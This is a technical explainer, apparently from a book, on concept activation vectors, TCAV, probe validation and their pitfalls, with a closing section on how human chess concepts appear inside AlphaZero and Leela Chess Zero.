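In the invented layer, the striped examples average (5, 2.5) and the plain ones (3, 1.5), so the difference is (2, 1). Adding stripes changes the activations by exactly this amount, turning the horse's (5, 0) into the zebra's (7, 1) and the plain shirt's (1, 3) into the striped shirt's (3, 4). The classifier's direction, (0.6, 0.8), gives more weight to unit 2 because this cancels out the difference between animals and garments. It therefore separates striped from plain perfectly, while (2, 1) does not, because the horse and the striped shirt have the same dot product with it.

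Using the difference of means instead of the classifier's CAV can change a TCAV result. For a photograph with the gradient (0.5, −0.5), the classifier's CAV, (0.6, 0.8), gives a sensitivity of 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. The difference of means, scaled to length 1, is about (0.89, 0.45) and gives about +0.22, so the photograph counts as positive instead of negative.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) argue that classifier weights are the wrong choice for TCAV because a classifier uses anything that helps it separate the examples, including signals unrelated to the concept. They tested the alternatives on computer-generated birds. Each of ten classes had one defining part, such as a particular wing or beak, and the other parts varied at random, so a network had to use the defining part to identify the class. The TCAV score for that part should therefore be far from 0.5.

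Pahde and colleagues found that the TCAV score was as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks they tried when they used the difference of means, but in only one of the three when they used CAVs from classifiers. Their measure ignores whether the score is above or below 0.5, so a score of 0 would count as a success even though the defining part should raise the class score. But in separate tests with known concept directions, the difference of means was also closer to the true direction in every layer they examined. The classifiers were better at detecting whether a picture contained the concept, and Pahde and colleagues recommend them for that purpose.

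Averages are also quick to compute. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the average of all the examples from the average of the concept examples, which gives the same direction as subtracting the average of the non-concept examples. Across a range of image networks, this was on average 46.4 times as fast as fitting a support vector machine. For ResNet50, the time per concept activation vector (CAV) fell from 135 seconds to 1.1, so 500 refits would take about nine minutes instead of 19 hours.

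Schmalwasser and colleagues present their vectors as a replacement that leads to the same conclusions. The two methods' accuracy at separating concept pictures from random ones differed by at most three percentage points in any network, and both ranked the same textures as important for ladybugs in GoogLeNet. The average cosine similarity between the two kinds of vector was between 0.81 and 0.90, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. Vectors this similar can still lead to different conclusions, since the two directions in the invented layer have a similarity of 0.89 and can give opposite signs.

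More recent work has tended to follow Pahde and colleagues. *E-TCAV* (2026) adopts an equivalent formula because it handles noise and units on different scales better. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) also uses a difference of means, but averages over image regions cut out by a segmentation program to keep the background from influencing the vector. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 examples per concept, twice as many as in the smallest sets in the original experiments.

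### Regression for graded concepts

Some concepts are a matter of degree. Pathologists grade breast cancer partly by the size, shape and texture of cell nuclei, and sorting nuclei into "large" and "not large" would be artificial. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, replace the classifier with a linear regression. They measure the concept in each picture, for example as the average area of the nuclei, and find the weighted sum of activations that best predicts the measurement. The weights form a vector that points towards larger values of the concept, and the rest of TCAV is unchanged. The study of chess concepts in AlphaZero also used regression, with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero.

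Graziani and colleagues applied the method to a network that classifies small patches of tissue as tumour or non-tumour, fitting the vectors on 300 patches of breast tissue. The score for the contrast of the nuclei's texture was 0.75, so increasing the contrast usually pushed the network towards "tumour". The score was 0.1 for correlation, a texture measure of how closely the brightness of neighbouring pixels is related, so increasing the correlation nearly always pushed the network towards "non-tumour".

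They also proposed a score that takes into account how well the regression fits and how consistent the sensitivities are:

Br = R² × (μ̂ / σ̂)

Here *R*² is the share of the variation in the concept that the regression explains, and μ̂ and σ̂ are the mean and standard deviation of the sensitivities. A vector that predicts its concept badly therefore gets a score near zero, whatever the signs of the sensitivities. For example, the regression could not reliably predict the Euler coefficient, a measure of shape, so its Br score was close to zero even though its TCAV score passed the significance test.

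### Text in place of example pictures

Collecting example pictures becomes the bottleneck when someone wants to test hundreds of concepts. CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned pictures, makes it possible to use text descriptions instead, because it gives a picture and a matching description similar vectors. In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) pass the same pictures through CLIP and the network being studied, then fit a linear map from the network's activations to CLIP's vectors. The map multiplies an activation vector *z* by a matrix *W*<sup>T</sup> and adds a constant. The dot product of *W*<sup>T</sup>*z* with a text vector *t* equals the dot product of *z* with *Wt*, so *Wt* is a concept direction in the original network's activation space, found without example pictures of the concept.

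After fitting the map once, researchers can test any phrase. For "red food", the best-matching class in one network was the American lobster, and the worst-matching pictures in that class showed uncooked lobsters, which aren't red. On a dataset with labelled attributes, the method ranked a picture with an attribute above one without it about 80% of the time.

*Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space* (Kim, 2023) takes the direction from "object" to "striped object" in CLIP's space, which isolates the stripes much as a relative CAV does. *LG-CAV* (2024) gives a shared pool of images to a model like CLIP, records how strongly each image matches the concept, and trains a CAV in the network under study to reproduce those scores.

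Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, scaled this approach up to tens of thousands of words. A version of CLIP rates how well each picture matches each word, and a regression predicts the ratings from the activations of a model that handles both pictures and text. As in TCAV, the method then computes a directional derivative along each resulting vector. It uses the log-probability of an answer such as "malignant" as the class score, and it averages the sensitivities instead of counting the positive ones.

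Researchers checked the results using models trained on pictures of simple shapes whose features they controlled. They compared each concept's importance score with the effect of actually changing the feature. The correlation was 0.53 overall and above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs of concepts.

In a harder test, one feature was correlated with the opposite label during training but with the label itself in the pictures used for the analysis. The method correctly gave that feature a negative influence in 92% of cases, compared with 18% for a method that only correlated CLIP's ratings with the model's answers. The model's activations and gradients therefore provided information that its inputs and outputs alone did not.

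The method failed on two pairs of concepts, both of which concerned position, such as left and right or top and bottom. The cause could be CLIP's ratings, the regression or the model itself. Saliency maps did badly in the caption experiment, but they are better suited to concepts of position because they show where the important pixels are in a picture.

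## Why a concept direction can mislead, and how to check it

A researcher can fit a direction to almost any set of examples, and the direction's label comes from the researcher, not from the network. A direction labelled "striped" may mix stripes with something else, or fit stripes only in one layer, one part of the picture or one collection of photographs. TCAV's significance test misses most of these faults because it only checks whether a score differs from chance.

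### One direction for detecting, another for intervening

Suppose a layer has two units. Unit 1 responds to both stripes and brightness, and unit 2 responds only to brightness. Brightness is a distractor, a signal unrelated to the concept. A picture with stripes of strength *s* and brightness *d* has the activations (*s* + *d*, *d*).

| Picture | *s* | *d* | Activations | Dot product with (1, −1) | Dot product with (1, 0) |
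|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, plain | 0 | 1 | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Bright, plain | 0 | 5 | (5, 5) | 0 | 5 |
| Dark, striped | 2 | 1 | (3, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| Bright, striped | 2 | 5 | (7, 5) | 2 | 7 |

The direction (1, −1) is the best detector. Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 cancels the brightness and leaves *s*, so a cut-off at 1 sorts all four pictures correctly. No cut-off works for (1, 0), because the bright plain picture scores higher than the dark striped one.

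Adding stripes to a picture, however, moves its activations along (1, 0), which is 45 degrees away from the detector's direction, (1, −1). For example, adding stripes of strength 2 to the dark plain picture changes its activations from (1, 1) to (3, 1). Moving the bright plain picture's activations by (1, −1) takes them from (5, 5) to (6, 4), which are the activations of a picture with stripes of strength 2 and brightness 4. Intervening along the detector's direction therefore adds stripes but also dims the picture.

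The same mismatch explains why the classifier's CAV and the difference of means could give sensitivities of opposite sign in the earlier invented layer.

The pattern-based CAVs of Pahde and colleagues find the direction for intervening by turning the regression around. Instead of predicting the label *t* from all the activations together, they predict each unit's activation *a* from the label:

h = cov(a, t) / var(t)

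With *t* = 1 for the striped pictures and −1 for the plain ones, the covariance is 1 for unit 1 and 0 for unit 2, so the result is (1, 0). For yes-or-no labels, this direction is the same as the difference of means. The formula also works when units have different scales, whereas a classifier's direction can become wrong. When Pahde and colleagues stretched the concept's axis by a factor of 1,000 in a simulation, the classifier's weight on that axis shrank, and its direction turned away from the concept.

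The method removes a distractor only if it varies independently of the concept. If all the striped examples are bright and all the plain ones are dark, only (7, 5) and (1, 1) remain. The difference of means is then (6, 4), and a support vector machine finds the same direction. This direction mixes stripes with brightness, and no formula can separate the two using those examples.

### Probes that learn the surroundings

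Real photographs have this problem because cars usually appear with roads and horses with grass. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how well a probe can perform by relying on such surroundings. They trained probes for 148 kinds of object on the activations of ResNet50, an image classifier. For each object, they collected false positives, which are pictures the probe accepted even though the object was absent. They then trained a new probe to distinguish these from other pictures without the object.

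The new probes were trained without examples of their target objects, yet detected those objects with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The directions from the new and ordinary probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet". Some false positives may have looked like the object itself, as a van looks like a car, so the surroundings may not account for all of the 74% accuracy.

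A more direct test put the objects in front of random backgrounds. Accuracy fell from 83% to 55% for ordinary probes and from 80% to 54% for differences of means. Probes trained to match the outlines of objects did better on the new backgrounds, but reached 61% at best. The altered pictures look unnatural, which could account for part of the fall.

The directions still captured part of the concept. Moving activations along any of the directions for "dog" raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, while the scores of most other classes rose about 50% of the time. We can't tell from high accuracy on ordinary photographs how much a direction represents dogs rather than their usual surroundings.

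### Entangled concepts

Two concepts can also become entangled because the network itself learned them together. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, studied this with Elements, a set of computer-generated pictures of coloured, textured shapes. They trained one network on pictures in which every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, another on pictures in which only triangles could be red, and a third on pictures in which red and triangles always occurred together. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were more similar in the second network than in the first, and in the third they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

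In the network trained on images where every triangle was red, "red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour was not part of the class's definition. Nicolson and colleagues think the network did not use colour, because it recognised all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles. This result supports their view but does not prove it, since a network could use red as extra evidence for a triangle and still classify the pictures correctly.

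One check is to compare the concept activation vectors (CAVs) of related concepts and see whether their similarities make sense. Researchers tried this on a skin-cancer classifier, using signs that dermatologists look for. CAVs fitted against random pictures were only 50–65% accurate. Fitting them against pictures that experts had marked as lacking the sign raised accuracy to 60–75%, but signs with opposite meanings then often had the most similar CAVs. The CAV for "regular vascular structures" was most similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures", probably because both were fitted against the same counterexamples.

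Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful scores, although many of the TCAV scores looked convincing. These scores agreed across layers, and irregular signs raised the score for cancer, as a doctor would expect. A plausible result is weak evidence for a direction if nobody has checked what the direction represents.

### Dividing the credit among correlated concepts

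Comparing CAVs can reveal entanglement but does not show which concept matters. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) attribute this problem to testing each concept alone. Suppose a layer has a single activation that encodes a patient's sex exactly, and income correlates with sex at 0.6 in the test data. Income alone then explains 0.6², or 36%, of the variation in the activation, even if the network does not represent income.

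ICON analyses all the concepts together, along with the outcome the network predicts. It finds the combinations of concepts that vary most closely with combinations of activations. Within each combination, it first assigns credit to the concept with the largest weight, then credits the others only for what they add. In the example, sex gets 100% and income gets nothing. If income went first, it would get 36% and sex 64%. Putting the largest weight first reduces false alarms, but it can deny credit to a weaker concept that the network does use.

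To test ICON, Rane and colleagues added the outline of a microscope lens to pictures of skin lesions. They first examined a network trained without this mark, using test sets in which the mark's correlation with melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON assigned the mark less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, while a linear probe assigned it up to 12%. When they trained networks on data in which more and more melanoma pictures carried the mark, the importance ICON assigned to it for the final output rose from about 0 to 43%.

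ICON was also applied to a network that predicted binge drinking from brain scans with 60% accuracy. It attributed the network's predictions mainly to sex, whereas a probe also linked them to several health-related concepts. When the network was retrained on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell to 53%, close to chance, which supports ICON's result.

ICON also reports how much of a layer's variation the listed concepts leave unexplained. In a network that predicts age from brain scans, about 22% of the output's variation was unexplained, even with age and 30 other concepts on the list. The remainder could come from a missing concept or from one that the network stores non-linearly, and ICON cannot distinguish between the two.

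### Dependence on the example set

The choice of photographs can affect a concept direction as much as the choice of concept. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) fitted two CAVs for each of 32 concepts in one scene classifier, one using ADE20k and the other using Pascal, both parts of the Broden dataset. Both sets of CAVs detected their concepts well, but the cosine similarity between the two CAVs for the same concept averaged only about 0.08 and was slightly negative for "rock".

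Ramaswamy and colleagues also used Network Dissection to label 123 units with each of two datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, and 60 of the units got very different labels. One was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The datasets differ in what their pictures show. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20k's.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend examples that resemble the network's training data. They also recommend concepts that are easy to learn, because a network is unlikely to recognise a bathroom by first finding a toilet if toilets are harder for it to recognise than bathrooms. Repeating the analysis with a second example set is an easy way to check both the direction and any conclusion drawn from it.

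*Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2022) shows that an attacker who tampers with the concept examples can also make an irrelevant concept appear important in TCAV's results, or hide an important one, without changing the network.

### Disagreement between layers

Kim and colleagues fitted a separate CAV in each layer. For two of these to mean the same thing to the network, a step along the earlier one should have the same effect as a step along the later one. If *f* turns the earlier layer's activations *a* into the later layer's, this requires, for every input:

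f(a + v<sub>1</sub>) = f(a) + v<sub>2</sub>

A single ReLU can break this rule. Suppose a later unit subtracts 3 from an earlier activation and replaces negative results with zero. Raising the earlier activation from 0 to 2 leaves the later unit at 0, but raising it from 5 to 7 moves the later unit from 2 to 4, so no fixed step in the later layer matches both cases. Nicolson and colleagues prove that the rule can hold only if *f* is linear, except for a component that repeats exactly with each step along *v*<sub>1</sub>. They consider this unlikely in a real network.

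In ResNet50, the CAVs for "striped" were more than 96% accurate in every layer tested, but they had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" in one late layer and not in earlier ones. In a network trained on Elements, "cross" raised the score for the class "solid red squares" in one layer and lowered it in another. Such conflicts were a minority. For 14% of the concept and class pairs in ResNet50, at least a quarter of the layers differed from the rest in whether the concept raised the class score.

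Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers because they suspect that each represents a different aspect of the concept. How a concept's prominence changes across layers can also be informative. ICON found the microscope mark in the early layers of both networks that had learned to use it and networks that had not, but it remained prominent in the late layers only in networks that had learned to use it. A researcher who tested only an early layer would have suspected both kinds of network of using the mark.

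### Dependence on position

Flattening a layer's grids into one vector gives a CAV separate weights for every position. If all the examples have stripes on the left, the CAV may represent "stripes on the left". To check for this, Nicolson and colleagues put the weights back into the grid and calculate the length of the weight vector at each position. If the lengths on the right are near zero, nothing there can affect the TCAV score.

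Comparing CAVs for the same concept in different positions can be useful when position matters. For the Elements class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes on the left had high scores, while scores for stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from chance. The comparison showed that the network treated the two sides differently, as the class required.

When position should not matter, a researcher can flip the example pictures at random or give each channel the same weight at every position. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that equal weights raised the accuracy of ordinary probes from 83% to 85%, and from 55% to 57% on random backgrounds. Equal weights also made the probe for "building" less likely to rely on an upper corner of the picture, where it had probably been detecting sky. However, such a direction can no longer express "left" or "right".

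### How much the probe does by itself

A probe can also learn a task without much help from the way a layer organises information. If it predicts parts of speech, for example, it may simply memorise that "walk" is a verb. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a comparison with a task that has no linguistic content. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes it, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, relabels the whole text accordingly and trains the same kind of probe on the result. The difference is the probe's selectivity:

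selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with 95% accuracy on the real task and 90% on the control has a selectivity of only 5 points, so memorising could explain most of its success. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy at tagging parts of speech, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

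Low selectivity does not prove that the layer lacks the concept, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats it as inconclusive. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored about 94% on parts of speech and 74% on the control task, which made it look like the least selective method, although other tests suggested the opposite. The control score was probably high because the control label depends only on the word. A layer that preserves each word's identity already contains everything the control task needs, so a high control score need not come from the probe alone.

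A control has to test for the particular shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a language model's written reasoning would work when copied into another run. Early states worked more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position. To check for this, one control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis still scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

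The AlphaZero study also compared its probes with controls trained on the raw input or on random targets. But a random-label control would not reveal that a probe detects roads instead of cars, because roads do not predict random labels.

### Noise in the TCAV score

Even a well-chosen direction can give an unreliable score, because TCAV counts only the sign of each sensitivity. If a concept has no real influence on a picture's class score, its estimated sensitivity is slightly above or below zero by chance, and the sign stays random however many examples the researcher collects.

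Schnoor and colleagues replace this vote with a smooth curve, Φ(*S*/τ), where *S* is the sensitivity, τ is its standard error from fitting the CAV, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If τ is 0.04, a sensitivity of 0.02 contributes Φ(0.5), or about 0.69, and one of 0.24 contributes almost exactly 1. TCAV would count both as 1. If the errors are normally distributed and every true value is equally plausible beforehand, Φ(*S*/τ) is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive.

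This suggests using all the examples to fit one CAV instead of dividing them among many. The new score does not remove all the noise. For a concept with no influence, each picture's contribution is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its variance is a third of a coin flip's. With enough examples, even a tiny positive influence scores close to 1, because the score measures confidence, not importance. The score also accounts only for sampling error, so a stable direction for the wrong concept can still get a high-confidence score.

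### Reliable signals in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, divide their input into tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image. Each token has its own activation vector, and averaging all the vectors can obscure a concept. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored each token by taking the dot product of its vector with a concept direction. Even in the best layers, only about 40% of the tokens that belonged to a concept scored higher than 98% of the tokens from inputs without it.

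The reliable evidence was in a few tokens with extreme values, called SuperActivators. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the directions for "animal" and "person" both responded to the dog, but only "animal" produced extreme values. The detector reports a concept if any single token passes a high threshold. On the photograph collection COCO, it scored 0.83 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, compared with 0.69 for asking the model directly and 0.67 for averaging over tokens. For most concepts, detection worked best when only the top 5–10% of the concept's own tokens passed the threshold.

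Goldberg and colleagues trace this to attention, the step in which each token collects information from the others. In their simplified model, a token with concept strength *s*<sub>i</sub> adds a weighted average of all the strengths to its own, and its weight on token *j* is proportional to exp(γ*s*<sub>i</sub>*s*<sub>j</sub>). Strong tokens therefore draw more from other strong tokens. For example, with γ = 0.5, eight tokens of strength 0, one of 1 and one of 2 have strengths of 0.30, 1.57 and 2.97 after one step. The gap between the two strongest tokens grows from 1 to 1.39, while the gap between the second strongest and the other eight grows from 1 to only 1.27. After many more steps, attention concentrates on the most extreme tokens and the relative differences among the strong ones fade.

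The pattern held for images and text and for most kinds of concept direction, but the choice of threshold made little difference for directions from sparse autoencoders, perhaps because their training already favours a few strong activations. Setting the threshold requires labelled examples. The finding also applies only to detection, so a direction that detects a concept well this way may still be the wrong one for an intervention.

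### Checks for a concept direction

- The fitting method suits the purpose: a classifier for detecting the concept, a difference of means for changing activations.
- A second example set from another source gives a similar direction and leads to the same conclusion.
- The direction still detects the concept without its usual surroundings.
- Its similarity to the directions for related and opposite concepts makes sense.
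- Several layers agree on the sign of its effect, or there is a reason why they should not.
- Its weights favour particular positions only if the concept does.
- The same kind of probe does much worse on a suitable control task.
- Any TCAV score comes with an estimate of its sampling error.
- An intervention along the direction changes the network's output as the concept should.

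## Human chess concepts inside AlphaZero

A few lines of code can detect whether a chess position contains a pinned pawn, so researchers studying chess concepts don't need to collect example pictures that might share other features. McGrath and colleagues used such code to label positions, then trained probes to predict the labels from the activations of AlphaZero, which had learned chess without human games. They did this for every block of the network and for checkpoints saved throughout training.

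### Setting up the probes

The network has the twenty blocks described earlier, with 16,384 activations after each. A block adds its result to the vector it receives instead of replacing it:

z<sub>d+1</sub> = z<sub>d</sub> + f<sub>d</sub>(z<sub>d</sub>)

Here *z*<sub>d</sub> is the activation vector at depth *d*, *z*<sub>0</sub> is the input, and *f*<sub>d</sub> is the calculation inside the next block. Training lasted a million steps, somewhat longer than for the original AlphaZero.

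The researchers took 93 concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8 and programmed another 116 themselves. The Stockfish concepts include the total score for a position and its parts. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) describes the main parts in a later version of Stockfish.

| Stockfish concept | What the code measures |
|---|---|
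| Material | Value of the pieces, depending on their type and location |
| Imbalance | Bonuses for particular combinations, such as a pair of bishops |
| Mobility | How many safe squares the pieces can move to |
| Space | How many squares in the centre are secure |
| Threats | Potential threats, such as attacks on the opponent's weak squares |
| King safety | Weak squares, the pawns sheltering the king, and the opponent's attacking chances |

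Many of the custom concepts are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the side to move is in check, can capture the opponent's queen, or has a pawn pinned to its king.

The positions came from 100,000 games in ChessBase, an archive of human chess. After removing duplicates, McGrath and colleagues used up to 100,000 positions to train each probe and another 30,000 to test it. For yes-or-no concepts, they balanced the data so that half the positions were examples of the concept.

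Each probe has one weight for every activation, plus a constant. Training chooses the weights *w* that minimise

Σ<sub>i</sub> (g<sub>w</sub>(z<sub>d,i</sub>) − c<sub>i</sub>)² + λ Σ<sub>j</sub> |w<sub>j</sub>|

The first sum adds up the squared differences between the probe's prediction *g* and the true label *c* across the training positions. The second adds up the absolute values of the weights, and λ sets how much this second sum counts. This penalty makes the probe sparse, with most of its weights at zero, which helps keep a probe with more than 16,000 weights from fitting chance patterns in the data. For graded concepts, *g* is a weighted sum of the activations. For yes-or-no concepts, a logistic function converts that sum to a value between 0 and 1.

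The score for a graded concept is *r*², the share of the variation in the labels that the probe predicts on the test positions:

r² = 1 − Σ(c<sub>i</sub> − g<sub>i</sub>)² / Σ(c<sub>i</sub> − c̄)²

Suppose Stockfish scores four positions at −2, 0, 0 and 2, and the probe predicts −1, 0, 0 and 1. The squared errors add up to 2, the squared distances from the average label add up to 8, and *r*² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. The probe ranks the positions correctly but predicts the extreme scores at half their size. Always predicting the average would give an *r*² of 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is the accuracy rescaled so that guessing gives 0, so an accuracy of 90% becomes 0.8.

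### How to read a what-when-where plot

McGrath and colleagues display all the scores for one concept in a "what-when-where plot", named for the concept (what), the training step (when), and the depth in the network (where). The invented example below is cut down to sixteen probes.

| Depth | Step 0 | Step 16,000 | Step 64,000 | Step 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
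| Block 5 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Block 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Block 20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Two of the study's controls lie along the edges of the plot. The top row shows how well a probe can predict the concept from the raw input, and it stays constant because training doesn't change the input. The first column shows the scores for a network with random weights. Even this network mixes the input in thousands of ways, some of which might happen to make the concept easier to predict. Only scores higher than both controls are evidence that training made a difference.

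In the example, the concept becomes readable between 16,000 and 64,000 training steps. It is most readable in block 10, and by the end of training it has become less readable in the last block.

In a third control, probes trained on random labels scored zero everywhere. No probe can predict a random label for a position it has not seen, so the zeros mainly show that the test data did not leak into the training data. This is weaker evidence than Hewitt and Liang's control task provides, because a probe can succeed at that task by memorising.

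The board determines whether a pawn is pinned, so the input already contains the answer. The blocks only rearrange the information until a weighted sum can extract it. McGrath and colleagues therefore interpret *r*² as a measure of how accessible the information is to a linear probe. A rise in the score doesn't mean that the network has gained information about a concept, nor does a fall prove that it has lost any.

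### Where and when the concepts appeared

For many concepts, scores were low throughout the network until about 32,000 training steps, then rose quickly. In a trained network, scores typically climbed over the early blocks and levelled off after about block 10. McGrath and colleagues reported that, from 64,000 steps onwards, probes for Stockfish's total score reached an *r*² above 0.75 after ten blocks.

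Stockfish's total score is the most striking match, but narrower concepts are a better test of whether AlphaZero represents human concepts. AlphaZero's value output and Stockfish's total score both estimate who is winning, and because both programs are strong, their estimates should often agree. A probe could therefore predict the total score from AlphaZero's own developing estimate, even if the network represented none of the parts from which Stockfish builds its score.

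One of these is whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move. Probes for it became more accurate all the way through the network, which suggests that later blocks were still processing threats after work on most other concepts had finished. McGrath and colleagues take this as a sign that the network looks one move ahead. That is possible, but the network could instead have learned to recognise common mating patterns without considering individual moves.

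Probes for pawn concepts often failed. The network may lack these concepts, or it may represent them in a form that a sparse linear probe can't detect.

Other concepts became harder to predict in later blocks or later in training. Probes could predict Stockfish's imbalance score from the early blocks but not from the last one. After about 100,000 training steps, its material score also became harder to predict from the later blocks. Stockfish's threats score first became easier to predict as AlphaZero improved, then harder.

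McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later blocks either choose moves or compute features that aren't on the paper's list of concepts. Because each block adds to the vector it receives, a concept can fade only if later blocks cancel it or add so much other information that the probe can't detect it. The network may also have replaced Stockfish's formula with a better one, which would look like fading even if the concept remained. The plots don't show which of these explanations is correct.

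The fading also occurs outside AlphaZero. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. They looked for six strategic concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (well-protected squares for a knight). Their best probes were up to about 85% accurate in the early layers, but accuracy typically fell to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18.

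They conclude that the representations behind strong play become less like human thinking. However, they compared layers within one network, not weaker networks with stronger ones. The early layers also contribute to the network's grandmaster-level play, since the late layers build on their output. The late layers may hold few readable concepts because they are used to produce a move.

### Repeating the study with an open network

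McGrath and colleagues also published what-when-where plots for a second training run with different random settings. Outsiders could not check either run, because DeepMind did not release AlphaZero's network.

Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, got around this by using Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project whose volunteers train chess networks in the same way. They took twelve checkpoints from a family of Leela networks with AlphaZero's architecture and probed every block for eight concepts, with random labels as a control.

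The plots for Leela closely resembled those for AlphaZero. Leela's network first learned to represent whether its side was in check, and soon afterwards whether either side's queen was under threat. Pawn concepts were clearer in the earlier blocks, so probing only the late blocks would have underestimated how well the network represented them. The plots were compared by eye, and the two projects' checkpoints do not correspond exactly, but the resemblance makes it unlikely that the main patterns were an accident of DeepMind's training runs.

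### The positions with a queen to capture

A probe's largest errors can be as informative as its average score. McGrath and colleagues examined the probe for Stockfish's total score at block 10, after a million training steps, and picked out the worst 0.05% of its errors, about 15 of 30,000 test positions. In 12 of these, the probe rated White's position more highly than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

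Suppose Black's queen has just taken White's queen and White can recapture. Stockfish's evaluation function counts the pieces on the board, so it scores White as a queen behind, or about nine pawns. Material will be level again once White recaptures. If the probe predicts a score closer to level, that counts as a large error, even though the prediction describes the position better than Stockfish's label does.

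McGrath and colleagues propose that the difference comes from how the two programs search. Stockfish extends its search while an exchange is in progress, so its evaluation function is rarely applied to a half-finished one. AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of an exchange, so it helps if its network takes the coming recapture into account.

Pálsson and Björnsson's evidence complicates this. They studied a small neural network that newer versions of Stockfish use in place of the hand-written evaluation. In the positions they inspected where the two evaluations strongly disagreed, the network was usually better at judging forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote, some of which take several moves to materialise. It had learned this without also learning to choose moves. They present this as an alternative to the view that AlphaZero's tactical ability comes from training value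 and policy together. The finding also suggests that unfinished searches are not the whole explanation, since Stockfish's search can play out exchanges itself.

Later work on Leela found more direct evidence that chess networks look ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) showed that Leela's policy network represents future moves and uses them in some positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considered more than one line of play, though this varied greatly between positions. It therefore seems plausible that the 12 outliers reflect a form of look-ahead, though the cause remains uncertain.

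The outliers also affect how to interpret every other score in the study. A probe can score poorly either because the network lacks the concept or because its version of the concept is better than that of the program that supplied the labels.

### Predicting AlphaZero's evaluation from concepts

Being able to read a concept from the middle of a network says little about its role in the output. McGrath and colleagues therefore tried to predict AlphaZero's value output directly from the concepts, without using the activations:

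v̂ = tanh(w<sub>1</sub>c<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>c<sub>2</sub> + … + b)

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, the scale of AlphaZero's value output. Suppose an extra pawn has a weight of 0.2 and an extra queen has nine times that, 1.8. The predicted value is then about 0.20 for a side that is a pawn ahead and about 0.95 for a side that is a queen ahead. A second extra queen would add little, because the game is already nearly won.

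The first concepts were the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. McGrath and colleagues fitted a weight for each piece type separately at each checkpoint, then divided the weights by that of a pawn. Chess books usually give a knight or bishop 3 points, a rook 5 and a queen 9. By 128,000 training steps, the fitted weights had come close to these values, although nobody had given them to AlphaZero.

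The second set was the six Stockfish concepts in the table above. The researchers divided each concept by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable, and averaged the results over three training runs. At the start, no weight differed significantly from zero. The weights for material and space became significant after 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility became significant only after 8,000 steps and grew substantially from about 32,000 steps, when the probe scores also rose sharply.

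Imbalance received a tiny weight at 32,000 steps, which soon fell back to almost nothing. This fits with the probes not finding it in the last block, since a concept with no direct role in the evaluation doesn't need to be represented there. But material also faded from the later blocks even though it was strongly related to the value output, so fading alone doesn't show that a network has stopped using a concept.

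A side with more pieces usually has more mobility and can make more threats, so dividing the credit among these factors is as uncertain here as in the earlier example of sex and income. The regression also doesn't show how the network computes its evaluation, because a formula with the right weights could predict the output of a network that works in a different way.

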